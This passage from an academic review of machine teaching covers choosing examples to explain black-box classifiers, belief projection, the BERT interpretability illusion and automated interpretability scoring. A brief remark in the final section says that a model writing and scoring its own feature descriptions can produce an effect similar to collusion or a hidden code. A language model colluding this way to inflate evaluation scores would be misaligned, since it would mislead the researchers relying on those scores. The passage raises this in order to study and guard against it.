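Chen and colleagues also let the teacher point to the part of an example that matters. They divide the learner's reasoning into choosing what to look at and deciding what it means. Suppose a learner expects a yes to depend on one combination of letters. The example "ABCD gives yes" leaves 15 possible combinations, and highlighting A and B reduces them to one. Chen and colleagues prove that in some cases the best teaching without highlights is worse than teaching with them by an arbitrarily large factor.

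They tested the method on five image datasets, two artificial and three real, first with simulated learners and then with people on Mechanical Turk. They report a clear advantage for teaching with highlights. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018) likewise found that selecting images and visual explanations together improved people's learning and their classification of new images.

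Both studies measured task performance, because participants were learning the correct categories. When examples are used to explain a black box, adding a wrong highlight can make an example inaccurate. Its label is easy to check by running the model, but a highlight is a claim about why the model gave that output. Highlights also reveal part of the rule, so their success is evidence for combining examples with other explanations rather than for examples alone.

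The order of the examples matters too. Sen et al. (2018) used a machine to arrange practice with visual representations like those in chemistry lessons. Participants who followed the machine's sequence scored better on the final test than those who followed a random sequence or one made by an expert in the field. But they made significantly more mistakes during training, so judging the sequences by performance in practice would have meant rejecting the one from which people learned the most.

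A teacher can also respond to the learner during teaching. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes machine teachers that have a model of the human learner and can use the learner's answers to track progress. In the letter model, such a teacher could show "AB gives yes" and then ask what the empty input gives. If the person also expects yes, the teacher would next show an example whose output is no.

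### Bayesian Teaching and belief projection

Studies of teaching usually have a correct rule that participants are meant to learn. To explain a black box, the teacher also has to convey the model's mistakes. Bayesian Teaching allows for this, because its target can be any belief about the model. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives the probability that the teacher selects an explanation x for a target Θ (theta) as

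P_T(Θ → x) = P_L(Θ | x) × P(x) / sum over all candidates x′ of [ P_L(Θ | x′) × P(x′) ]

Θ is what the person should come to believe, such as the model's output on a particular image. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that the simulated learner believes it after seeing x, and P(x) is the teacher's initial preference for x, which can favour simpler explanations.

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the best explanation maximises the product P_L(Θ | x) × P(x). If P(x) falls by a constant factor for every letter in the examples, taking logarithms turns this into

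log P_L(Θ | x) − λ × δ(x)

where δ(x) is the number of letters and λ depends on the factor. This is another way to write the trade-off between what the learner achieves and how complex the examples are. Take the set of eight letters that leaves the learner undecided between the letter model and its rival, and the set of nine letters that teaches the model for certain. They have P_L values of 1/2 and 1. If P(x) halves with each letter, the two sets are equally good. With any smaller penalty, the set of nine letters is better.

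*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* tested the approach with 631 participants in 15 conditions. Participants saw images and predicted which of two categories an image classifier had chosen for each. One image, for instance, showed a barn that the classifier had labelled a flagpole. Participants received no feedback. In the condition with the fullest explanations, they saw two examples of each category, selected because they were likely to lead a simulated learner to the classifier's answer. The simulated learner was a version of the classifier with a different final step. Participants in this condition also saw saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that were important to the classifier.

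The main comparison was between 66 people who had both the examples and the maps and 76 who had neither. Each person made about 150 predictions. The researchers included twice as many images that the classifier got wrong as images it got right. The table shows how often predictions matched the classifier's output, first for two imaginary participants and then for the two groups.

| Participant | All images | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
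|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recognises every image and expects the classifier to agree | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Real participants without an explanation | 49.8% | 85.3% | 32.5% |
| Real participants with examples and maps | 55.0% | 78.9% | 44.0% |

Without an explanation, participants mostly predicted that the classifier would choose the same label they did, which the researchers call belief projection. The explanation made participants better at anticipating the classifier's mistakes, but also led them to expect some mistakes the classifier did not make.

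Overall, achieved fidelity rose modestly, by about five percentage points. A person who recognised every image and always expected the classifier to be wrong would have scored 67% without learning anything about which images it gets wrong.

The size and even the direction of the gain depend on the mix of images. If the rates in the table held for other mixes, the explanation would increase fidelity only for a classifier that is right on less than about 64% of images. For one that is right on 80%, fidelity would be about 75% without the explanation and 72% with it. A user might still want the explanation, since overlooking a mistake can do more harm than suspecting one that isn't there. That would be a reason to value error detection separately, but it wouldn't show that users can predict the model better overall.

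This comparison also cannot show how much of the gain came from choosing the examples well, because the control group had neither examples nor maps. The researchers describe it as a generous test. In their other analyses, saliency maps helped people detect errors in familiar categories, and the examples helped them predict correct outputs in unfamiliar ones. So the maps may account for much of the improvement in detecting errors.

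In a second study, participants chose between examples that the method rated as helpful and examples that were random or misleading. They slightly but reliably preferred the helpful ones. This gives some support to the method's model of the learner, but a preference does not show that people learned more. The method also used the same simulated learner for everybody, which *I-CEE* (2023), a later approach to explaining image classifiers, describes as a limitation.

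### Learning where the AI fails

Many users, such as a doctor who can make a diagnosis herself, mainly need to know when the system's advice is worse than their own judgement. They don't need to predict every output. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, chose examples to teach people to recognise when the advice is worse.

They assume that a person starts with a habit of either relying on the AI or not, and learns a lesson about similar cases from each example. On a new case, the person follows the lessons from any examples that are similar enough, and falls back on the habit if there are none. The person decides how far each lesson extends, but the teacher tries to influence that decision.

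Suppose again that the correct rule in the letter world is "A and B", and that a person knows this but always relies on the model. They get CD, ACD and BCD wrong. The teacher then shows them CD with the lesson "don't rely on the model here", and they apply it to every input that differs from CD by at most one letter. They now use their own judgement on C, D, CD, ACD and BCD, rely on the model for the rest, and get all 16 answers right. This took one example, whereas teaching the model's full rule took at least five. The person may still be unable to say what the model outputs on C or D.

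Finding the best set of such lessons is computationally hard in general. Mozannar and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that repeatedly adds the example and range that reduce the person's expected errors the most. If every lesson is right throughout its range, they prove that

errors with the chosen set ≤ (1 − 1/e) × errors with the best set + (1/e) × errors before teaching

where e ≈ 2.718 and both sets have the same number of examples. If a person would make 20 errors without teaching and 10 with the best set, the chosen set leaves fewer than 14. The guarantee holds for people who learn as the model assumes.

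The main experiment used questions that require combining facts from two passages. The researchers removed one supporting sentence from each pair of passages, which made some questions impossible to answer from the text and gave participants a reason to use the AI. They found that a real question-answering system failed in only a few small regions, so they simulated an AI with errors in clearer regions to check whether participants had learned the right lesson.

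For each teaching example, participants answered the question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting cases and a description of the surrounding region, which were meant to show how far the lesson applied. Finally, they wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI.

About half of the participants who went through the teaching correctly worked out where the AI failed, and those participants improved at the task. They may have been more attentive or better at the task to begin with, so their improvement does not show what the same lesson would have done for the others. The result does show that about half of the people who study examples selected with a mathematical guarantee can still miss the lesson.

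The written rules are a useful by-product because researchers can inspect them, at least when people can put what they inferred into words. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that others could turn such rules into guidelines for using the AI.

In an earlier study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues picked seven examples by hand to teach people about an AI that answers questions about images. People became better at detecting its failures. An algorithm for choosing examples may not always be necessary when someone already knows roughly where the AI fails.

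### Examples against rules

Someone who already has a readable rule could show it to people instead of examples. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations in a system that advises people on managing their diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither kind of explanation improved task performance compared with no explanation, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

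This counts against the assumption that examples are naturally easier to learn from. It is less relevant to machine teaching, because each explanation covered only one decision. An example chosen to justify the advice for one situation does not necessarily help people work out the system's general rule.

Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on how complex the rule is. Sumers et al. found that language had an advantage for complex rules, while in the Island Game the longest explanation did harm. These results need not conflict, because a teacher can adapt language to the learner and leave out what the learner would not absorb, whereas the explanations in the Island Game were translations of a learned program.

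None of these experiments compares a short formula with the best set of examples for the same model. This would be easy to do with the letter model. One group would read "(A and B) or (C and D)", another would see the five examples that teach it, and both would then predict the outputs for all 16 inputs. The group with the formula would probably predict more accurately if participants could keep looking at their explanations. The result would be harder to predict if the researcher removed both explanations before the test, as Ai and colleagues did, or used a rule such as "at least three letters are present" and required the formula to be written as a list of letter combinations.

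### The missing curve

The proposal to trade example complexity against achieved fidelity implies a curve showing the fidelity people reach at each level of complexity. None of these experiments has measured that curve with people. The study of belief projection varied how helpful the examples were but not their number, which was four whenever it used any. Mozannar and colleagues plotted accuracy for sets of up to about 100 examples, but they simulated the learners and measured task performance rather than fidelity. Marti-Perez and colleagues varied the detail in their time series, but their learner was GPT-4.1. Ham and colleagues related complexity to what people learned, but the people were learning a set of motifs rather than a model's outputs.

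An experiment could trace the curve using the five levels that the letter model already provides, with sets of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 9 letters. In the study of belief projection, scores had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, judging by the confidence interval for the group with explanations. With the same spread, about 63 people per level would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two levels, at the usual threshold of 0.05. Five levels would take about 315 people, half as many as took part in that study. Scores on the letter task may vary more, since some people will find the exact rule and others won't, and the number of people needed grows with the square of the standard deviation.

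The experimenter should also record how long people study the examples. Otherwise, a larger set might look better only because participants spent more time on it.

Such an experiment could also test whether a true example can make people's predictions worse, as "AB gives yes" does for the simulated learner that counts letters. A person might instead conclude from this example that A and B are both necessary, and predict the model's outputs better than before.

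## When examples lead the learner to the wrong rule

A learner who prefers short formulas can learn the letter model from five examples: AB and CD give yes, while AC, BD and AD give no. A person who knows the alphabet may notice that both inputs labelled yes contain neighbouring letters, while none of the inputs labelled no do. The rule "two neighbouring letters are present" therefore also fits all five examples.

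### Neighbouring letters

On the 16 inputs made from A, B, C and D, the neighbour rule differs from the model only on BC, so its fidelity is 15/16. If inputs may also contain E and F, which the model ignores, the neighbour rule gives yes on inputs such as EF and ADE, where the model outputs no. It then agrees with the model on only 49 of the 64 inputs, or 77%, and all 15 errors are false positives.

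The explainer's simulated learner would not have revealed the problem, because it has no information about alphabetical order. To a person, the neighbour rule is a single familiar idea, but the simulated learner has to express it using only "and" and "or". For four letters, the rule becomes "((A or C) and B) or (C and D)". This has five letters, counting C twice, which is one more than the model's own formula, so the simulated learner rejects it.

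Adding "BC gives no" refutes the neighbour rule and also keeps many other learners from inferring the wrong rule. The table shows how many rules still fit each set if the learner assumes only that the rule depends on A to D and that an extra letter never turns a yes into a no.

| Examples shown | Letters | Rules that still fit | Lowest agreement among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB, CD (yes); AC, AD, B (no) | 9 | 4 | 14/16 |
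| AB, CD (yes); AC, AD, BD (no) | 10 | 2 | 15/16 |
| AB, CD (yes); AC, AD, BC, BD (no) | 12 | 1 | 16/16 |

The nine-letter set was the shortest for the learner who prefers short formulas, but it leaves the most room for error with any other learner. Two rules fit the second set, the model and the neighbour rule. With six examples, only the model fits, so the learner's preferences among rules no longer matter.

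Dropping the remaining assumptions lengthens the explanation more. If the learner doesn't know that E and F are irrelevant, the explainer can include both letters in every input labelled no, which gives ACEF, ADEF, BCEF and BDEF. Six examples are still enough, but they contain 20 letters instead of 12. A learner who thinks that an extra letter might turn a yes into a no has to see every input.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed can grow with the number of possible learners the teacher has to allow for. In one construction, each input is a list of numbers, and the correct output is yes if all the numbers are positive. Each learner looks at only one position in the list and assumes the output depends on whether the number there is above some threshold. For lists of three numbers, the inputs are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and the same lists with every number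 made negative.

A teacher who knows that the learner looks at the first position needs only (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3), but one who doesn't know the position needs all six inputs. If the teacher leaves out (1, 2, 3), a learner who looks at the first position sees a yes only for lists that begin with 2, so it may put the threshold at 1.5 and get (1, 2, 3) wrong. With k positions, two examples would be enough for any one learner, but a set that works for all of them needs 2k examples.

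### Aligning the priors

An explainer can avoid the drawbacks of robustness by finding out how the learner thinks. *Teaching and explanations: aligning priors between machines and humans*, a 2021 book chapter by Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, addresses this subject. Håvardstun and colleagues later called a teaching system aligned when its simulated learner's prior is similar to the human learner's.

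Alignment between the simulated learner and the person matters because of how the system chooses examples. It keeps a set if the simulated learner infers the right rule from it, and it favors smaller sets. A small set is consistent with many rules, so the learner's prior determines which one they infer. A person with a different prior may infer a different rule, and the simulation will not show this. A more efficient set is therefore often riskier, as the nine-letter set is here.

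How much alignment helps depends on the people and the inputs. Suppose one reader in five thinks of neighbouring letters and the others infer the model correctly. On the 16 inputs without E and F, average agreement after the five examples is 98.75%, so the sixth example can add only 1.25 percentage points. If E and F may appear and the other readers know to ignore them, average agreement is 95.3%, and the sixth example can add 4.7 points using the same two letters.

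The priors can differ. A person who counts boxes on a Karnaugh map and one who counts letters in a formula will both infer the model from the six examples if they consider only rules in which extra letters do no harm. Differences matter when the priors disagree about rules that fit the examples. The explainer therefore needs to know which wrong rules a person is likely to think of. Knowing that people prefer simple rules isn't enough, because "neighbouring letters" is simple too.

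### Quizzing an unknown learner

A teacher who can ask questions may not need to know the learner's prior in advance. After the five examples, the teacher could ask what the model outputs on BC. If the learner is thinking of neighbours, they would answer yes, and the teacher would then show "BC gives no" as a sixth example. A learner who had inferred the model would answer no and wouldn't need it.

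Dasgupta and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. In each round, the learner adopts a rule that fits all the examples so far, and the teacher tests that rule on every input. The teacher can see the learner's answers but not the rule itself, so here the *learner* is the black box. The procedure works as follows:

1. Give every input the same small weight and draw a random threshold for each.
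2. Find the inputs on which the learner's current rule is wrong. If there are none, stop.
3. If the total weight of these inputs is below 1, double their weights, and repeat until it reaches 1.
4. Show the learner each input whose weight has risen above its threshold, with the correct label, and let the learner choose a new rule.

An input is therefore more likely to become an example if the learner keeps getting it wrong. Let |X| be the number of inputs, |H| the number of rules the learner considers, and t the number of examples that a teacher who knew those rules would need. The teacher doesn't know the rules, but needs an upper limit on how many there are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure ends within t × log₂(2|X|) rounds, and

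expected number of examples ≤ (1 + t × log₂(2|X|)) × ln(|H|/δ)

Suppose there are 20 features that are each present or absent, the learner considers a million rules, and six examples would be enough for a teacher who knew those rules. With δ = 0.1, the limit is about 2,050 examples. That is far more than six but only about 0.2% of the million or so possible inputs. For the letter model and the 168 rules in which extra letters do no harm, the same formula gives a limit of 230 examples, so the guarantee is useless because there are only 16 inputs to show.

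The larger difficulty is the number of questions. In the example with 20 features, the teacher may have to test the learner on a million inputs in each of up to 126 rounds, for a total of over 130 million questions. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure suits machines better than people. They also prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the learner must ask about or show every input, because the learner's rule might be wrong on just one and the teacher can't know without checking it. An explainer who accepts a fidelity of about 95% can test a random sample instead.

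Their experiments used machine learners. In one, the teacher chose examples for a support vector machine from 4,000 points arranged in two crescents. It selected 19 points in five rounds, and training on these brought the learner within 0.01 of the accuracy it reached with all 4,000. From a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, the teacher needed only 4,445, but that is still too many examples for a person to study as an explanation.

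Dasgupta and colleagues consider a learner who can answer "don't know" when the rules that still fit disagree about an input. The teacher goes through the inputs in random order and shows the label only when the learner gives that answer. A computer can check whether its remaining rules disagree, but Dasgupta and colleagues consider this less realistic for people. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues supports their view, since most participants failed to notice when an explanation left a question open. Someone who thinks of neighbours would confidently answer yes on BC, so the teacher would not show them the label.

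The basic guarantee has to cover a learner who always adopts the rule that fits the examples but is least convenient for the teacher. Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner’s Behaviour*, prove better guarantees for easier learners, including one that moves to a rule close to its current one and one that picks at random among the rules that fit. People may resemble the first of these if they adjust a rule after a surprise instead of starting again.

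Some evidence suggests that interaction helps people. Guerra, Melo and Lopes (2020) assumed that the teacher knows how students learn in general but not the values that describe each student, and found that this gap made machine teaching considerably worse. In their user study, a class learned better from an interactive teacher than from one that chose the examples beforehand. Their teacher has an easier task than the one Dasgupta and colleagues analyse, because it starts with the right general model of the learner and only has to adjust the details.

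### Estimating what each user knows

*I-CEE* explains an image classifier by showing each user training images chosen to suit them, along with the classifier's labels and saliency maps. It first looks for concepts, such as colour or shape, in the classifier's internal numbers. Before the teaching begins, the user labels some images, and the method gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1 so that a copy of the classifier with these weights reproduces the user's labels as closely as possible. A weight near 0 means that the user makes little use of the concept.

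This copy becomes the simulated learner. For each image x, the method computes

g(y | x) − g(y | x, e)

where y is the classifier's label, e is the saliency map, and g is the probability that the simulated user assigns to y. It selects the images with the largest values, which are those where the map lowers the simulated user's confidence in the classifier's label the most. The reasoning comes from a psychological finding that people learn more from a correction when they were confident in their mistake.

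A simulation shows why it matters which user the images are chosen for. The classifier sorted images of coloured objects into four classes, and one simulated user noticed only colour while another noticed only shape. The user who noticed colour predicted the classifier well after training on images chosen for them, but poorly after training on images chosen for the other user. In simulations with low-resolution photographs of everyday objects, the method did better than Bayesian Teaching, but some simpler ways of choosing images did better still.

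The human study had 100 participants. Half saw examples chosen by *I-CEE*, and the other half saw examples chosen by Bayesian Teaching. Each participant saw 20 explanations per task and then predicted the classifier's labels for 15 new images, so the study measured achieved fidelity.

| Task | Result of *I-CEE* compared with Bayesian Teaching |
|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 11.5% higher accuracy (p = 0.007) |
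| Bird species | no significant difference |
| Six bird images that the classifier got wrong | 46.3% correct, against 40.3% |

The last row is weak evidence. Each percentage summarises about 300 answers, so even if the answers were independent, chance alone would fairly often produce a six-point difference.

The study also did not estimate its participants' expertise. The researchers had prepared the examples for an imaginary user who could tell apart only two of four similar classes. They then had participants study the images under two labels to give them the same confusion. The traffic-sign result therefore shows that examples can work better when they fit what people misunderstand, but not that a system can discover those misunderstandings from a short test. *I-CEE* leaves the number of answers needed for a good estimate to future work.

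Such a test can also detect only rules that its concepts can express. If the concepts for the letter world were single letters and pairs that the model uses, no set of weights would describe a person who thinks about alphabetical order. The teacher could only fit the weights as closely as possible to a few puzzling answers.

### Hiding data or changing the learner

Even a perfect estimate doesn't help if the learner can't represent the target. Cicalese and colleagues let the teacher aim for the best approximation the learner can represent. For the learner who used only "and" and "or", the best approximation of "exactly one of A and B is present" was "A or B". The explainer could teach that rule only by leaving out AB.

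Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, in *Teaching to Learn*, call this kind of selection manipulation and give a measure of it:

manipulation = difference between the model the learner would infer from all the data alone and the model they infer with the teacher

Researchers have proved that if a learner's way of thinking is unsuitable for the task, the teacher must either manipulate the learner or risk leaving them with a worse model than they could have reached, unless that way of thinking changes.

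Their example is an assistant that helps someone choose variables for a linear model. The user doesn't know about collinearity, where two variables carry nearly the same information, and would include both if both seemed useful. The assistant can get a good model by never suggesting the second variable, but the user will make that mistake with the next dataset. If the assistant explains collinearity instead, the user can choose well from the full data without help.

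Çelikok and colleagues therefore judge a teacher partly by how well the learner later does similar tasks alone. In their experiments with simulated users, teaching this way improved later performance. An explainer could similarly teach the idea of "exactly one of" first and then show AB along with the other inputs. A person who thinks of neighbours might need only the sentence "alphabetical order plays no part". That sentence is a statement about the rule rather than an example, but it corrects many related wrong guesses at once.

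This remedy fits the idea of alignment, except that here the person becomes more like the simulated learner. It takes away some of the freedom that Håvardstun and colleagues see as the advantage of examples, because the explainer influences the terms in which people think. But it also removes the explainer's reason to hide anything.

### Examples that mislead about a neuron

Neural network researchers face the same problem when they try to work out what a single neuron responds to. A common method is to run the network on a large collection of texts and list those that activate the neuron most strongly. These texts are the teaching set, and the researcher, as the learner, looks for what they share.

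Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, an older language model from Google that represents each sentence by 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences with the highest values in four collections. For neuron 221, the sentences depended on the collection:

- Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs.
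- Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event.
- Among sentences from novels, somebody took an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

Each list suggests a clear concept, and a researcher who used only one collection would have no reason to doubt it. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

The letter model can produce this effect. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the model outputs yes. In a collection of texts where D never occurs, only AB and ABC activate it, which suggests the rule "A and B". In a collection where A never occurs, only CD and BCD activate it, which suggests "C and D". Each description fits its own collection exactly but misses half of the rule.

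To check how easily people see patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators examine each group of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups taken from neurons but in only 14% of the groups picked at random, so the patterns are mostly real. But they also found patterns in 82% of the groups taken from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. So finding a pattern is poor evidence that a particular neuron has a meaning of its own.

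Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences with the highest values often come from one small cluster and share a topic for that reason alone. Sentences from different collections also occupy largely separate regions, so each collection supplies a different cluster. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

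Some directions have a consistent meaning across collections. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activity for 23 to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested. The trend held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

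A list of the strongest activations also lacks negative examples, here inputs that don't activate the neuron. In the letter model, negative examples did much to rule out wrong rules. Without them, the list resembles a teaching set that contains only AB and CD, which can't rule out "neighbouring letters" or "any two letters". Adding negative examples would help, particularly if the researcher picks them to test the most tempting wrong description.

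### Automated interpretability

A modern language model has too many neurons and features for people to inspect one by one, so researchers use another language model to do it. In automated interpretability, this model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other texts. Researchers score the description by how closely these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

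In the terms used for examples, this score is achieved fidelity with a machine as the learner. The learner writes out the rule it inferred, so people can inspect it. But a high score can come from easy test texts. If the neuron follows the letter model and D is missing from both the examples and the test inputs, the description "A and B" gets all 8 possible inputs right. On the 8 inputs without A, the same description always predicts that the neuron is inactive and is right on 6, no better than a description that predicts inactivity for every input.

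The inactive texts in the test matter too. With six letters, the neuron is active on 28 of the 64 inputs. The description "neighbouring letters" correctly predicts all 28, so a test on active inputs alone would give it a perfect score, but it is wrong on 15 of the 36 inactive inputs. A fair score therefore needs inactive texts that resemble the active ones. It also needs texts from collections that the describing model has not seen.

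Researchers also average these scores over many features to compare sparse autoencoders. The average can be the same whether all the descriptions are fairly good or most are excellent and some are badly wrong.

The scores are less informative about human understanding. If the same language model writes the description and makes the predictions, both steps share a prior. A vague phrase may then be enough for the model to recover the right feature, while a person would think of something else. The effect on the score is similar to that of collusion, even if no code was intended. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the student network in OpenAI's teaching experiment learned the concepts better than people did.

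A direct check would be to give people the same descriptions and test texts and compare their predictions with the language model's. If the predictions agreed closely on a sample of features, researchers could put more trust in the automated score for the rest. If they didn't, the features on which people failed would show where the model's prior differs from theirs.
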